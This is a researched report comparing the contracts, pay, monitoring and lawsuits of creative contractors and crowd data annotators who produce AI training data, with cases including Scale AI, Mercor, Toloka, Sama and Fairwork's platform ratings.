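The contracts can also cover work a contractor wrote earlier. If a writer includes earlier work in a Toloka task, the owner may use it only as part of the delivered text. HumanSignal takes a broader licence, which covers rights in earlier material on which the new work is based and mentions using them to train models. A novelist who adapts an unpublished chapter for HumanSignal might therefore license the original chapter for training too.

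Under an ordinary book contract, the author usually keeps the copyright and licenses it to the publisher for an advance and royalties. Her name is on the cover, and she can often get the rights back if the book goes out of print. A writer who works through Toloka gives up all of this for one payment. Many books, however, never earn their authors more than a small advance.

Screenwriters give up less ownership, since Hollywood studios normally own the scripts they commission. A screenwriter who works on Toloka instead of under a union contract mainly loses the guaranteed minimum fee, the screen credit, residuals, and the studio's contributions to her pension and health insurance. Losing the credit may hurt her most, because it helps her get the next job.

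### Secrecy

Toloka's contractors must keep the customer's identity and the instructions for each task secret while they have an account and for five years afterwards. HumanSignal treats contractors' own work as confidential and does not let them keep copies without permission. A poet therefore cannot show a magazine or another employer the poems she wrote for a HumanSignal customer.

HumanSignal expressly allows contractors to share information about their pay, except those who handle pay records as part of their job. Toloka's secrecy clause has no exception for pay. Since Toloka sets the fee in the terms of each task, and those terms are confidential, a contractor could reasonably fear that telling a colleague what she earned would break the rules. She is still allowed to report Toloka to a government agency.

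Secrecy can also protect employers who don't pay. Rojas's AFP article *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan data worker in Colombia. Fuentes said that one employer failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after an update to its payroll software. She could not name the employer because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so other workers could not learn from her which company to avoid.

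### Tests, deductions and dismissal

Toloka does not pay for skills assessments unless it states otherwise, though contractors may have to pass one to get a task. Mercor's *Work Trials* describes a paid test that some applicants take before an offer. Each person can have only one, so it would have been little help to Fowler, the screenwriter with 20 contracts.

Mercor's hourly contracts pay for logged time regardless of the quality of the work. But Mercor reviews the logs every week and deducts time if the timer was running while the contractor was idle or if screenshots show no activity. A screenwriter who thinks for 15 minutes without touching the keyboard could lose $13 at Fowler's first rate of $52 an hour, though she can dispute the deduction.

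Mercor also offers contracts, typically for projects involving rubrics, that pay only after it has approved every assigned item, so a contractor who completes nine rubrics out of ten earns nothing. Mercor may also void the contract without further notice if the customer changes its plans. Toloka's terms are fairer on this point, because if it cancels a task through no fault of the contractor, it pays for the completed part.

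Toloka promises no minimum amount of work. It may end a contractor's access for its own convenience, giving notice only where the law requires it. Mercor sometimes gives contractors a trial period with set targets before removing them for late or poor work. It may withhold pay if a contractor falsifies work, misuses AI or shares confidential material.

Contractors can also face new terms in the middle of a project. Mercor closed Musen before offering the project's contractors lower-paid work elsewhere. It can instead amend an existing contract to replace hourly pay with a fee per task, but it cannot apply the amendment to work already done. Depending on the amendment, a contractor who rejects the new terms may keep the old ones, or Mercor may pause or end the contract.

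### What happens to recorded interviews

Mercor uses data from applicants' AI interviews to evaluate them and to train its own matching models. It says it does not use the data to train outside AI models. In an older privacy policy, Mercor told workers that it might send interview recordings, transcripts and résumés to other companies' language models for evaluation. Both statements can be true, since a model can grade an interview without being trained on it, but applicants have to trust both Mercor and the other company not to train those models on their data.

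Applicants can ask Mercor to delete their accounts and recordings, but this does not remove data from companies that have already received it.

### Arbitration

Toloka requires contractors in the United States to take most disputes to a private arbitrator, normally a retired judge, and to do so individually. These include disputes over pay and over whether a contractor is really an employee. HumanSignal has a similar rule.

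Suppose a writer did 12 hours of unpaid training that she thinks should have earned $25 an hour. Her claim is worth $300, too little to interest most lawyers. If 10,000 contractors with the same claim could sue together, their claims would total $3 million. The ban on joint claims can therefore mean that no one sues.

Arbitration can be fair to someone with a larger claim. Under Toloka's terms, the arbitrator normally hears the case near where the contractor worked and can award whatever the law allows an individual. Toloka pays the costs specific to arbitration where the law requires it. Contractors can also file many separate claims at once, which can be expensive for a company, and Toloka's terms include special procedures for such filings.

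### California's test for misclassification

California presumes that a worker is an employee. A company that treats her as a contractor must prove that she is free from its control, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she independently works in the same trade. If it cannot prove all three, she is an employee, entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, breaks, and repayment of work expenses. Treating an employee as a contractor is called misclassification. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains the test from the viewpoint of a law firm that represents workers.

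HumanSignal's terms follow the test closely. The company agrees not to control or supervise contractors and describes their tasks as outside its usual business. Contractors declare that they already have an established trade of the same nature as the work. These terms alone do not prove that the workers are independent contractors, because the company must also show that the facts match them.

#### Freedom from control

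The vendors' best evidence concerns working hours. Outlier's *Our Mission* says that contributors decide when and how much to work. DataAnnotation, which Surge AI owns, advertised similar freedom and a choice of projects, at $20 or more an hour. Toloka's contractors can refuse any task. Scale AI's posting for Turkish writers required at least 20 hours a week, which suggests control, but California's law would not normally protect someone working in Turkey.

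A vendor can let people choose their hours and still control how they work. Outlier limits the time for each task, while Mercor requires time-tracking software on its hourly contracts and caps weekly hours. Toloka seems to have drafted its terms with this problem in mind. They allow it to track time to calculate pay and detect fraud, but not to score productivity or discipline anyone.

Scoring is more ambiguous evidence of employment. A magazine editor does not become a freelancer's employer by judging her article, asking for changes, or never commissioning another. But scoring looks more like supervision when a reviewer checks every task against detailed instructions and the vendor removes people whose scores are low.

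#### Work outside the usual business

Vendors have the most trouble with this part of the test. Scale AI and Surge AI sell training data that contractors make, so it is hard for them to argue that a contractor who writes demonstrations works outside their usual business.

Mercor tracks contractors' hours, reviews their work and decides whom to remove from a project. Its main customers, the developers of large AI models, are paying for the work as well as for recruitment. A vendor could argue that it runs a marketplace, and Mercor describes its fee as a margin on what companies pay for a contractor's work, charged for finding, vetting and placing people.

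#### An independent trade

Creative workers may fit this part of the test better than most data workers. A novelist who regularly sells short stories has a trade of her own, and writing one for Scale AI is arguably the same kind of work. Ranking a chatbot's answers is much less like her work for publishers. McCanna, the journalist who joined Outlier soon after finishing her degree, hardly had an established business.

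Some contracts also restrict whom contractors can work for. Mercor's older terms barred them from working for any client it had introduced to them until two years after their engagement ended, unless Mercor agreed. Toloka lets contractors work for anyone, including its competitors.

A vendor that failed the control or usual-business part of California's three-part test could not classify a novelist as a contractor just because she has an independent trade. But the state exempts some freelance writers, editors and translators from that test and applies an older, more flexible one if, among other conditions, they can negotiate their rates. A vendor might try to use this exemption for people who write stories, but standard contracts and fixed rates would weaken its case.

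### The lawsuits at a glance

| Case | Court | Filed | Main allegation | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinney v. Scale AI | San Francisco Superior Court | December 2024 | misclassification and unpaid time | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval |
| Schuster v. Scale AI | federal, northern California | January 2025 | psychological harm | before the court in August 2025 |
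| Agape v. Scale AI and HireArt | San Francisco Superior Court | 9 May 2025 | wage theft | complaint seeking class status |
| Suit against Surge AI | San Francisco Superior Court | 20 May 2025 | misclassification and unpaid training | complaint on behalf of a proposed class |
| Esson v. Mercor and similar suits | federal, northern California | from April 2026 | failure to protect personal data | Mercor denies wrongdoing |
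| White v. Mercor | federal, northern Texas | 8 May 2026 | misclassification | Mercor asked for arbitration in June 2026 |

### Scale AI's $12.5 million settlement

In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI, the staffing firm HireArt, and executives including Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale AI recruited people for Outlier with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when they went over a time limit.

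McKinney also alleged that Scale AI took periodic screenshots of contractors' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. His law firm, Clarkson, said that Scale AI also demanded unpaid training and was more likely to dismiss people who complained. In January 2025 another worker sued over similar practices, alleging that she often worked ten hours a day and was paid for five. That would have halved her advertised hourly rate on those days, even before counting any entrance tests.

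Scale AI disputed McKinney's claims. As the case headed for trial, the two sides settled with the help of a retired judge. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether the company's contractors were employees. The law firm King & Siegel argues that Scale AI settled because it would have struggled to prove that the contractors were free from its control and worked outside its usual business. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the firm is seeking clients with similar claims.

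The court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which normally means a judge considers it fair enough to put to the people it covers. They can usually object before the judge decides on final approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale AI or its affiliate Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. It excludes Turkish writers who contracted with Smart Ecosystem unless they lived in California.

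Individual payments could be small. If lawyers' fees and other costs took a third of the fund and 10,000 people shared the rest equally, each would get about $833. If 50,000 people shared it, each would get about $167. A payment of that size might cover most of what was owed to someone who did a few hours of unpaid training, but very little of what was owed to someone who worked full time for a year.

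### Agape's suit and the federal inquiry

Chloe Agape, who worked for Scale AI from New York, sued the company and HireArt in May 2025 for wage theft and other breaches of labour law. According to Gazetteer SF, she started as a contractor in November 2023, was a full-time hourly worker by March 2024, and was later promoted to a salaried role. Her allegations therefore cannot rest only on freelancer status. The McKinney settlement covers California residents, so it may not cover her.

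On the day she sued, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI that had begun under President Biden. The decision ended federal scrutiny but was not a finding that Scale AI had paid people properly. It also did not affect claims under California law, which McKinney continued to pursue.

### The suit over psychological harm

To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, developers need examples of such requests, and they often pay people to write them. In January 2025 a group of Outlier workers sued Scale AI in the federal court for northern California, alleging that the company had them write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. Rojas saw court documents in which plaintiffs said they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide, poisoning and murder. The case, Schuster v. Scale AI, was still before the court in August 2025,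 according to the National Law Review.

Scale AI told Rojas it would not discuss the litigation but acknowledged that some of its work includes sensitive content. It said that it always warns workers beforehand, that they can stop a task at any time, and that it offers mental health resources and an anonymous support line. It also said its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates.

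A right to stop protects people only if they lose little by using it. A contractor who would lose the fee by abandoning a task after 15 minutes, or who fears getting fewer tasks afterwards, has a reason to continue. Toloka promises not to penalise people who leave tasks with explicit content, but whether it pays for the time already spent depends on the task.

Scale AI's statement about pay could be true of its rates but wrong about what some people earned for all their time, including unpaid hours. John's pay in Britain, for instance, was just above the minimum wage for his paid hours but below it when his unpaid training is included.

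Contractor status also affects workers who become ill. American employees can usually claim workers' compensation for an injury at work without proving their employer was at fault. Toloka tells contractors it will not provide this cover unless the law requires it, so a writer might have to sue to get any compensation.

### The suit against Surge AI

A worker sued Surge AI in San Francisco in May 2025 on behalf of himself and other contractors. The suit alleges that the company deliberately misclassified them to gain a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Surge AI's clients included OpenAI and Meta.

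In *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, Clarkson Law Firm alleges that Surge AI required contractors to complete training and learn about each project without pay, and gave them little or no say over their projects' type, subject, deadline or pay. DataAnnotation's advertisement, by contrast, invited people to choose their projects and work on their own schedule. Both descriptions could be true for a contractor who can choose only among the projects on her screen, and a court would have to decide whether that choice gave her real independence.

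The suit seeks unpaid wages and overtime, penalties, and an order to stop the alleged practices. These claims, including statements by Clarkson's lawyers about wage theft on a "massive scale," remain allegations.

Anyone considering a separate claim has limited time. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists a time limit of three years for claims under California's wage laws and up to four for unfair business practices. A Californian poet who did unpaid training in September 2023 would have until September 2026 to bring an ordinary wage claim, and possibly until September 2027 to claim unfair business practices. A pending class action can extend the time for people it covers.

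### The suits against Mercor

In April 2026, several Mercor contractors sued the company in federal court in northern California over a data breach the previous month. HR Dive identifies one of the cases as Esson v. Mercor.io Corporation. The number of suits soon reached at least seven, according to the Wall Street Journal article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. The exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data, and screenshots of contractors' computers.

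For people in film, a stolen screenshot could expose a studio's unreleased script. Mercor's promise not to sell interview recordings does not protect them from theft. Plaintiffs also allege that the company monitored contractors' devices and shared background checks with its partners. The Jerusalem Post reported that Mercor denied wrongdoing.

The following month, a contractor named White filed a proposed class action against Mercor in Texas, alleging misclassification. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). That request is about who should decide the dispute, so a judge can grant it without considering whether White was an employee.

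White may not be able to rely on California's presumption of employment in Texas. Clarkson suggests that people outside California who work for companies based there may have claims under California law, but it is a plaintiffs' firm, and the argument would depend on the contract and where the person worked. If the judge sends the case to arbitration and enforces a ban on joint claims, White would have to continue alone, and winning would not require Mercor to pay anyone else.

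## How the work differs from low-paid crowd annotation

Underpaid workers doing very small tasks supply most of the labour behind AI, according to the report *Data Work in Egypt* (2026). This work, known as crowd annotation, existed before vendors began recruiting poets. One of the best-documented cases is from Kenya, in the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Labelling harmful text for OpenAI

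In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose staff in Kenya labelled data for American technology companies. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructed the project from payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Workers read each passage and chose a label for it. OpenAI used the labelled passages to train a program to recognise descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and built it into ChatGPT to keep such text from reaching users.

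Around three dozen people did the work, with a separate team for each subject. Three of them told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Some passages were longer than 1,000 words and took about four minutes just to read. Sama said the target was 70 passages, or nearly eight minutes for each.

By Sama's figure, its labellers had about as much time for each passage as the writers who edited machine prose for Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu spent on a paragraph. Those writers made about $33 an hour, while Sama's labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Most of the labellers had a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 for working with explicit material. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not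 say which jobs paid near the top of that range.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the labellers took home 11% to 16% of that. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. The difference in generosity is smaller than it appears, because Sama's price also covered offices, benefits and supervisors, and its workers' share is measured after tax. Mercor's contractors work at home and pay tax out of their share.

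The labelling also required interpretation. One worker could not tell whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, and asked OpenAI's researchers. The documents Perrigo saw contain no answer. The labeller had to choose a category for a scene that a novelist could leave ambiguous.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a passage he had read. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful, because managers wanted them to be more productive. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

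Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories under a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Four employees said managers gave them another reason, an article Perrigo's magazine had just published about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Some of the labellers lost their jobs. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of a junior labeller's combined salary and bonus. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

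### Pay by the task

Sama paid its labellers a salary, but many annotators earn only from the tasks they finish. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan in Colombia whose employer failed to pay her about $900, told Rojas she works for five platforms and makes between 5 and 25 cents a task. Anthropic says it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. To earn that much, Fuentes would have to complete 64 tasks an hour at 25 cents each, or 320 at 5 cents.

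Ephantus Kanyugi has labelled images in Kenya since 2018. He said labellers preparing crime-scene photographs for an AI system have to zoom in on dead people's wounds and trace their outlines. He received no mental health support. Tracing a wound takes care and can last much longer than a few seconds.

Rojas reports that Remotasks pays about one cent for tasks that can take several hours, while Outlier lists work for experts at $30 to $50 an hour. Scale AI owns both platforms. Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi labour group with about 800 members, compares the pay on Remotasks to "modern slavery". Scale AI says its rates match local minimum wages, but one cent for several hours' work cannot meet any minimum wage. Either those tasks are exceptional or the company's assurance is wrong about Remotasks.

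Other reporting makes the one-cent figure more believable. Tynan's *AI chatbots are the new digital sweatshops* quotes a Washington Post investigation of Remotasks in the Philippines, where workers had earned as much as $200 a week. After Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela in 2021, pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than a cent. A vendor could not cut a California poet's fee that far, because she would quit long before.

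Kenyan labellers say Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Scale AI says it closed accounts for breaches of its rules and paid for all completed work.

### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork (2023), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, gave Remotasks one point out of ten, for measures against overwork and excessive competition between workers. Fairwork awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and a platform must earn the first point in each category before it can get the second. Researchers read the platform's terms, question its managers and survey its workers. They withhold a point when they find no evidence that a platform meets the standard, so a low score can result from missing evidence as well as bad practice.

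In its next ratings, Fairwork (2025) gave Remotasks two points, including a new one for health and safety. Remotasks had also begun to pay for the time people spend loading and reading a task before they annotate it, and had limited how many tasks one person could claim. But Fairwork still found too little evidence that Remotasks paid on time for all completed work, or that most workers earned their local minimum wage.

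Appen scored 3, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, the oldest of the large crowd platforms, scored 0. Upwork, the freelance marketplace where New York University researchers hired people to summarise short stories, scored 1, lower than Remotasks. The summarisers still earned up to $33 an hour because the researchers chose to pay well, which Upwork did not require. Two translation platforms scored much higher, Translated with 8 and Creative Words with 7, so a platform can sell language work to businesses and still meet most of the standards. The ratings cover 16 platforms but not Outlier or Mercor.

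Fairwork also surveyed 776 platform workers in 100 countries, though the sample was not representative. Online work was the main source of income for 58% of respondents. About 31% had gone unpaid for work at some point, and 38% had been paid late. Four in ten did not know they could appeal a platform's decisions.

Alejandra, a worker in Peru described in Fairwork's report, edited video and made social media content for a performing arts project until it closed during the pandemic. She then found Appen through LinkedIn and worked six to nine hours a day, including unpaid training and qualification tests. She aimed to earn $10 to $15 a day, which comes to between $1.11 and $2.50 an hour, but on some days she made only $1 or $3. After a retinal tear in 2023, she could not work for two months and earned nothing. In September 2024, the morning after she reached her daily limit of $30, she found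 her account on a client's platform deactivated. Four months into Appen's investigation, she still had no explanation.

In a separate assessment, Fairwork (2025) lowered Sama's score from 5 to 3. The scale is for firms with offices and staff, so the score is not directly comparable with Remotasks' 2. Fairwork interviewed 32 workers and confirmed that Sama paid reliably and above the legal minimum, but time spent correcting tasks, in meetings or in wellness sessions could go unpaid. Sama changed its overtime policy when Fairwork pointed this out. It offers no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for several years.

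Sama's lowest salary in Kenya is now about $238 a month, almost exactly what the junior labellers on the OpenAI project got with their bonus. McCanna, the journalism graduate on Outlier, earned that much in under seven hours.

### A survey of American data workers

The comparison with Kenya and Peru mixes two differences, the kind of work and the country. Research by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, helps to separate them. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them.

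TechEquity and AWU-CWA's questionnaire, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, was open to adults who had worked on data for AI in the United States within the past six months. The organisers posted it on social media and shared it through networks of workers. People with complaints had more reason than others to fill it in, so its percentages do not describe the whole workforce. Respondents included content writers, search raters and chatbot evaluators, and their employers included Scale AI, Mercor, Accenture and Mechanical Turk.

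Median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. Median hourly pay was $21 for full-time employees, $20.50 for contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees. 23% had health insurance through their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid.

Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker with the median wage and hours would earn $13.59 an hour if three hours of waiting a week were unpaid, and $11.76 if eight were.

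Among contractors, 56% trained without pay, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Over half of all respondents took unpaid tests to qualify for work. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some time, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker got no useful answer from support for three months, until a manager who liked their work had the suspension lifted.

Alphabet Workers Union (2025) said when it announced the results that poor conditions in the Global South were also widespread in American data work. The evidence supports this for unpaid tests, empty queues and unexplained suspensions, but is less convincing for wages. Even after eight hours of unpaid waiting, the median American respondent would earn six to nine times what Sama's labellers took home. Rent in Virginia or California absorbs much of that difference, and 22% of respondents said they had been homeless because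 they could not afford housing.

### Unpaid hours in both kinds of work

John, the Outlier contractor in Brighton, spent a quarter of his time on the platform in unpaid training, which cut his effective pay from $15 to $11.25 an hour. The unpaid share of his working time can be compared with that of workers paid at very different rates.

| Worker or study | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Unpaid share |
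|---|---|---|---|
| American survey, median week with eight hours' waiting | 29 | 8 | 22% |
| John, over three months on Outlier | 36 | 12 | 25% |
| Platform workers in the Global South, average week | 14.8 | 7.8 | 34% |
| Fowler, first screenwriting-era contract | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The figures for the Global South come from a 2022 study that AlgorithmWatch cites. A larger share of the screenwriter Fowler's time was unpaid than the average worker's in that study, partly because her project was short. Because her pay rate was higher, she still earned $26 an hour with unpaid time included, rather than a dollar or two.

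### Point by point

| | Creative contracts | Crowd annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Degree, portfolio or professional record, then tests and sometimes an interview by software | Registration and qualification tests; some annotators also have degrees |
| Task length | Minutes for a ranking, hours for a story or script | Seconds or minutes for most labels, hours for some images |
| Room for judgement | Wide in a story, narrow in a rating with fixed criteria | A choice between set labels, with some difficult cases |
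| Advertised rate | Mostly $15 to $75 an hour in the US; under $5 for Turkish writers in 2023 | Often cents a task; Sama's staff took home up to $2 an hour |
| Unpaid time | Tests, guidelines, training and waiting | The same, plus searching for tasks |
| Continuity | Projects can close within days | Tasks come and go; staff contracts may last as long as a client's project |
| Disturbing content | In some users' chats and in safety testing | The main material on some projects, absent from others |
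| Monitoring | Timers, screenshots and reviewers | Timers, targets, accuracy scores and suspensions |
| Ownership | The vendor or client normally takes all rights | The client normally takes all rights |
| Means of complaint | Support staff, arbitration and some lawsuits | Support staff, labour groups and some lawsuits |

The two columns differ most clearly in pay, task length and room for judgement, and least in ownership, monitoring and unpaid time. But a novelist who gives up the rights to a story loses more than a labeller who gives up the rights to a box around a pedestrian, because a magazine might have bought the story and the labeller could not have sold the box elsewhere.

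Workers on crowd platforms also do creative work, and they too can lose credit for it. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), a study of platform workers in Bangladesh, found that clients and platforms imposed secrecy agreements and kept finished work out of portfolios. Some threatened legal action against workers who claimed authorship. A designer in Dhaka and a screenwriter in Los Angeles can therefore both have work they cannot show, though the screenwriter may have older credits.

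Vendors monitor creative workers and crowd annotators in similar ways because they pay both groups by time or by task and rarely see them. Outlier uses an on-screen timer from the software firm Hubstaff, and a contractor who pauses it to go to the toilet isn't paid for the break, according to AlgorithmWatch. Time limits can also make pay uncertain. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about projects that gave workers two hours to trick a model into breaking its rules and paid nothing to anyone who failed.

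Neither creative contractors nor crowd annotators have an easy way to complain, and distance from coworkers and vendors makes it harder. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that even Uber drivers meet on the street, while data workers may know each other only from Facebook groups. American workers can sue a US vendor at home, as Outlier workers did over psychological harm. Suing is harder for someone in Nairobi or Lima, who may have a contract with a foreign company and a claim worth a few hundred dollars.

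The Platform Work Directive of 2024 could help workers in the EU. Fairwork describes it as a rare law that covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and that includes rights to information about automated decisions. Leïla Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass it, complained to Rojas that it does not mention click workers. A general rule for platforms can cover annotators without naming them, but annotators may then have to prove in court that it applies.

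### How vendors sort people by country and credential

Not all data workers can choose the better-paid jobs. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, found that lead companies reserve some of the best-paying tasks for people who speak a particular language or live in a particular country, and that North America is the preferred location. People in excluded countries turn to specialised intermediaries, which offer lower-paid assignments. Scale AI's posting for Thai writers, which offered a higher rate to US residents, fits this pattern.

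The same study reports that most data workers are highly educated, well beyond what most of their tasks require, so education does not explain who ends up with crowd work. In Rojas's report, the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed click workers from 30 countries, similarly describes their wages as low for their schooling. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) attributes low pay in the Global South partly to workers' foreign status, and cites research that found bias against international workers on many platforms. The same degree may therefore lead to fewer opportunities for a worker from Caracas than for one from Chicago.

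*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared data workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France between 2018 and 2023. It concluded that the supply chains for this work resemble colonial relationships and add new inequalities to old ones. Most of that evidence predates the boom in hiring writers, but the postings for Turkish and Indian writers show that vendors also set pay by country for creative work.

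How the work is organised also varies from place to place. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), which covers Europe, Africa and Latin America, contrasts open marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk with firms that recruit and manage workers much as an ordinary company does. Labellers at Sama, one such firm, had salaries and supervisors. Outlier's contractors are better paid but have neither, so higher pay does not always come with steadier employment.

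How much a credential raises pay depends on the task. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) used data from micro1, an American vendor, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. In the quarter of cases with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, people earned 35% to 50% more per hour than in their main jobs. On routine tasks they earned about the same as in their main jobs. A lawyer who normally earns $60 an hour would thus earn $81 to $90 on a hard task that requires a scarce credential, and about $60 on a routine one.

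None of the four fields is creative, and the data come from a company that benefits from showing that it pays well. Professionals are also unlikely to accept work that would mean a pay cut, so the absence of losses is not surprising. But the spread within each field suggests that vendors pay for more than the diploma, since otherwise the lawyer would earn the same premium on every task. The finding also matches the accounts of GlobalLogic's raters with doctorates, who described earning a modest premium for nearly the same work as everyone else.

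Developers mixed crowd workers and skilled writers from early on. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's first large collection of human preferences came mainly from Americans on Mechanical Turk with "master" status, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. Anthropic later recruited on Upwork too. More than 70% of these annotators had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says Anthropic's researchers selected annotators who wrote well, expecting them to judge responses better. About half of OpenAI's annotators, by contrast, were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

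Anthropic was looking for good writers on Mechanical Turk, a platform notorious for low pay. The UCLA Anderson Review mentions a letter in which legislators cited an estimated median wage there of $1.77 an hour. That estimate covers the whole marketplace, so it doesn't show what Anthropic paid.

### One trade or two

The case for treating creative contracts and crowd annotation as separate kinds of work rests on pay, screening and original writing, but pay depends more on location than on the type of work. Scale AI's poetry posting, at $25 an hour, offered 19 times the lowest wage at Sama. Within the United States, $25 is about 1.7 times the median in the union's survey, so most of the 19-fold gap is between countries. A Turkish writer on $3.24 an hour in 2023 earned closer to a Kenyan labeller's wage than to an American poet's. The comparison is rough, because the survey included writers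 and Sama's figure is after tax, but no plausible correction would make the type of work matter more than location.

Screening for writers can be strict. Outlier invited Tynan, a veteran technology journalist, to apply for work as an "AI English Writer" at up to $25 an hour. It asked for a degree in a writing-related field from a "Top 50 University", his grades, a background check, a video interview and an exam. Tynan had ChatGPT write his cover letter, and Outlier then sent him a second invitation at $35. Such requirements keep most people out, but those who pass may spend their days rating chatbot answers, as Partika did. A good annotator on Mechanical Turk could do much of that work.

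Original writing is the strongest reason to treat the two as different. A buyer of labels can make up for individual mistakes by paying more people. If three annotators each choose the right label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. Three cheap labels can thus be better than one fairly good one, which gives the buyer a reason to look for low wages and makes each annotator easy to replace. A story has no majority answer, so the buyer has to find a better writer, and that writer has some power to ask for more.

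However, a writer has this advantage only while she is writing. When she ranks two answers, the vendor can compare her choice with other people's and replace her if she disagrees too often. Outlier's advertisements listed ranking and fact-checking alongside writing a short story, so one contractor could do expert work and something close to crowd annotation on the same day, at the same rate.

Vendors also run both kinds of work. Scale AI offered work to Turkish writers on Remotasks itself, and Appen, which invited poets to apply, paid Alejandra by the task in Peru. Tynan suspected that Scale AI adopted the Outlier name to escape bad publicity about Remotasks, though he called this "total speculation". A separate brand would also help to recruit graduates who would not answer an advertisement for one-cent tasks. Contracts for both kinds of work usually treat people as self-employed, guarantee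 no hours and let the vendor close a worker's account.

People move in both directions between this work and crowd annotation. Fairwork notes that Upwork, Fiverr and other freelance marketplaces, where people once went for writing and design, now also sell data services for AI. Alejandra moved from editing video to Appen when her own field shut down. In the United States, contractors who lost better-paid projects at Mercor could end up watching videos for $16 an hour, on projects that don't pay a screenwriter for her credits or skill. That rate is also the least Anthropic says its suppliers may pay a data labeller.

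The evidence favours distinguishing between tasks rather than between two groups of workers. Commissioned fiction, acting and hard editing differ from labelling in ways that affect both pay and bargaining power. Creative workers who rate, rank and check are doing annotation, usually but not always for better pay. The protections that matter most depend on the task. Writers have more to lose from a transfer of copyright, while labellers of violent material need limits on exposure much more urgently. Both would benefit from paid tests, notice before a project closes and a person to hear appeals.

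Calling only one group experts can also hold down the other's wages. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found that African data workers are using lawsuits and campaigns to get companies to recognise their expertise and qualifications and improve their conditions, not to reject the work itself. According to the study, calling them an "underclass" can undermine that effort, even when the writer is sympathetic. In Nairobi, the Data Labelers Association has drafted demands for an employment contract with equitable pay, the right to organise, breaks, and psychological support after viewing harmful material. Most of the screenwriters and journalists who train AI as freelancers have no such contract either.
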